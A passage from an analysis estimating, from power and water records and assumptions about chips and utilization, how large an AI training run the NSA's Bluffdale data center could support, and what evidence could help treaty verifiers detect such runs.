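The error arises because the multiplier describes the most power a server might need, and servers seldom draw that much. Pilz and colleagues found that peak power averaged about 1.5 times the power reported to TOP500, and they scale up the reported figures before using them. Doing the same for Frontier gives 37 MW and about 36,000 chips, very close to the true number. The formula works for a building's design capacity but tends to undercount chips when the input is an average load, as it is in the water-based estimate for Bluffdale.

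The speed estimate is also roughly right. Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflops, according to HPE, on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, closer to what AI uses. H100s using Frontier's 24.6 MW would have a combined theoretical peak of 17.4 exaflops. Frontier reaches about two thirds of that, but its chips are from an earlier generation and the benchmark measures achieved speed, not theoretical peak.

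Using the wrong speed figure would cause a much larger error. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which suit scientific simulation, and Frontier is more than eight times as fast on the lower-precision benchmark. At half its lower-precision speed, Frontier would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. An estimate based on its TOP500 speed would be well over two years, even with no allowance for lost time. A leaked TOP500-style figure for an NSA machine would be similarly misleading without a description of the machine's chips.

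### Small beside a commercial campus

Neither site is large by the AI industry's standards. The biggest campus in Epoch AI's data, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has 1,037 MW for its computers. Bluffdale's design load is about 6 percent of that, and the 100 MW planned at Oak Ridge is less than a tenth of it. Colossus 2 could in principle complete 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

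Bluffdale is not the largest data center in Utah. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute lists a commercial one in West Valley City at 270 MW and another, under construction in the west of the state, at 1,400 MW.

Bluffdale has lost its lead mainly because other sites grew. In January 2019, Summit, a public machine at Oak Ridge, needed 13 MW, the most of any leading AI supercomputer, according to Pilz and colleagues. Bluffdale already had five times that much power for its computers. The first AI supercomputers to pass 100 MW appeared in 2024, and by March 2025 the largest needed about 300 MW. Governments' and universities' share of AI supercomputing capacity fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to 15 percent in 2025.

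The most powerful government machine that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. It had 22 percent of the capacity of the leading commercial system. Filling Bluffdale's 65 MW with H100s would give the NSA about the same capacity as El Capitan, which would be very large for a government but ordinary for a big AI company.

### Large enough for a leading model

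The power of a commercial campus is a poor guide to what one training run needs, because companies also use the same buildings to run experiments and serve customers. Pilz and colleagues calculated that from 2019 to 2025, the largest industrial AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

Anthropic has given a more direct measure. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, adds that this figure includes the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, and that many models used considerably less. Outside estimates had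 generally been higher. Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Bluffdale's known power is therefore enough for a training run of that size. On 2026 hardware, the run would take 78 days at the load inferred from water use, or 36 days at the design load. This doesn't show that the NSA has done such a run or owns the chips for one, and press reports from the spring of 2026 make it unlikely that the site has a large cluster of the newest chips. But being smaller than commercial campuses doesn't by itself make the site too small to matter for AI.

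In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, including the Fable series, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable model and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for the one Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. With 2026 hardware, 65 MW would be enough to complete the smaller run in about three and a half months. Unless the NSA used 8-bit arithmetic or better chips, the larger run would take nearly eighteen months, which is probably twice as long as is worthwhile. The power supply therefore limits the site to runs about as large as the largest of 2026, which are much larger than most runs that year.

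The final training run is also only part of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. If the final run took 10 percent of the budget, developing a 10^26 FLOP model would occupy Bluffdale's 65 MW of 2026 hardware for about a year. With 30 MW of H100s, it would take nearly four years. These figures are rough because the shares measure spending, and experiments usually get less work out of each chip than final runs do.

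The NSA might be able to skip much of that work by copying published methods or starting from an existing model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results at the end of pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after further training. An agency that obtained a pretrained model could look for similar gains without repeating pretraining, and might need much less power than the table shows.

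However, different developers can get different models from the same number of operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. An agency without Anthropic's methods would probably get a weaker model from 10^26 FLOP. The Claude figure shows that a run of this size can produce a leading model, but the NSA would need expertise as well as electricity to do the same.

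### How wrong the estimate could be

The next table starts from the case of 30 MW and H100s, which reaches 10^26 FLOP in 137 days. The last column shows how changing each assumption on its own would affect the size of a run.

| Assumption | Value used | Plausible range | Effect on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computer power used by AI servers | 100% | 0–100% | × 0 to × 1 |
| Average site load | 30 MW | 28–50 MW | × 0.9 to × 1.7 |
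| PUE | 1 | 1.1–1.4 | × 0.7 to × 0.9 |
| Average load as a share of installed capacity | 100% | 60–100% | × 1 to × 1.7 |
| Chip generation | H100 | A100 to 2026 hardware | × 0.55 to × 1.75 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | × 1 to × 2 |
| Utilization | 40% | 15–50% | × 0.4 to × 1.25 |
| Length of the run | 137 days | 1–9 months | × 0.2 to × 2 |

The share of power that goes to AI affects the estimate most, because it is the only assumption that can reduce the answer to zero. But the share need not be high for the site to matter. With 2026 hardware, less than a third of 30 MW would be enough for 10^26 FLOP in nine months.

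Of the other assumptions about the site and its machines, utilization and chip generation matter most, and plausible values for each vary by more than a factor of three. Utilization is easy to overestimate because owners have trouble measuring it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20 percent utilization over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent is considered healthy. The software for one job on 288 chips reported 54 percent because it overcounted operations, while hardware counters showed 26 percent. Forty percent utilization is realistic for a well-run final training job but optimistic for a new team.

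Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, lowers average utilization further. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for this stage because the model spends much of it generating answers. If half of a run's operations were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization and the other half ran at 40 percent, the overall rate would be 16 percent, and the run would take 341 days instead of 137.

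The NSA's chips could be anything from the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, which does a little over half as much work per watt, to the hardware in the newest campuses. Epoch AI usually infers the chips in a data center from its owner's purchase records, but there are no such public records for the NSA, so an outsider has to guess. Training speed also depends on the number format. Epoch believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would double the peak speed, although runs do not always gain the full benefit.

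If all the power for computers went to AI chips, the run would take about 2.7 years with the least favorable values for every other assumption about the site and its machines, and two weeks with the most favorable values. In the most favorable case, the load and installed capacity would together exceed 65 MW, so the calculation stops at the design limit. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a few months is a sensible central estimate. However, the two results differ by a factor of about 70, which is too wide a range to justify a figure given to two digits.

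### What one more fact would add

Electricity readings from Bluffdale that included peak demand would establish the site's average load and show roughly how much equipment was installed. This would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 70 to a little under 30. The remaining uncertainty would come mostly from the chips and how well the NSA used them, and the lower limit would still be zero.

Metered electricity use could rule out some past training runs, because a run of a given size needs a minimum amount of energy. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision takes about 98,000 megawatt-hours with H100s and 56,000 with 2026 hardware. A site that used less than this in a year probably did not complete such a run that year, unless it used 8-bit arithmetic or was unusually efficient. This test cannot rule out a run at Bluffdale, where water records imply electricity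 use of at least 245,000 megawatt-hours a year.

Satellite images could provide a similar check. Epoch AI estimates a building's capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, and expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a Google data center in Omaha, the method gave almost exactly the cooling capacity stated in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooler for another and got a badly wrong estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The method would add little at Bluffdale, whose design load is already public. It could be more useful for Building 5300, if the building's cooling equipment is visible and serves no other building.

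A record of chip deliveries would be much more useful than any of these. A verifier who knew that 20,000 H100s had gone to Bluffdale would no longer need to estimate the site's load, its PUE, the chip generation or the share of power used for AI. Only utilization, the number format and the length of the run would remain uncertain, and the first two together span a factor of about seven. The lower limit would also rise above zero for the first time, because the record would show that the agency owns machines that can train AI.

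Such a record would have to be nearly complete, because 21,000 chips would be about one in 750 of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The chips might also go to a contractor and be registered in its name, as the servers in HPE's contract with the NSA presumably were.

Lower treaty thresholds make power records even less useful for detecting training runs. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, according to IT之家. A run of that size would take two weeks on 30 MW of H100s. The same chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 33 hours. A 10^24 FLOP run spread over nine months needs only about 107 H100s and 150 kW, half a percent of the load inferred at Bluffdale. A change that small would be indistinguishable from normal variation in a site's electricity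 or water use, so a verifier would have to find the chips.
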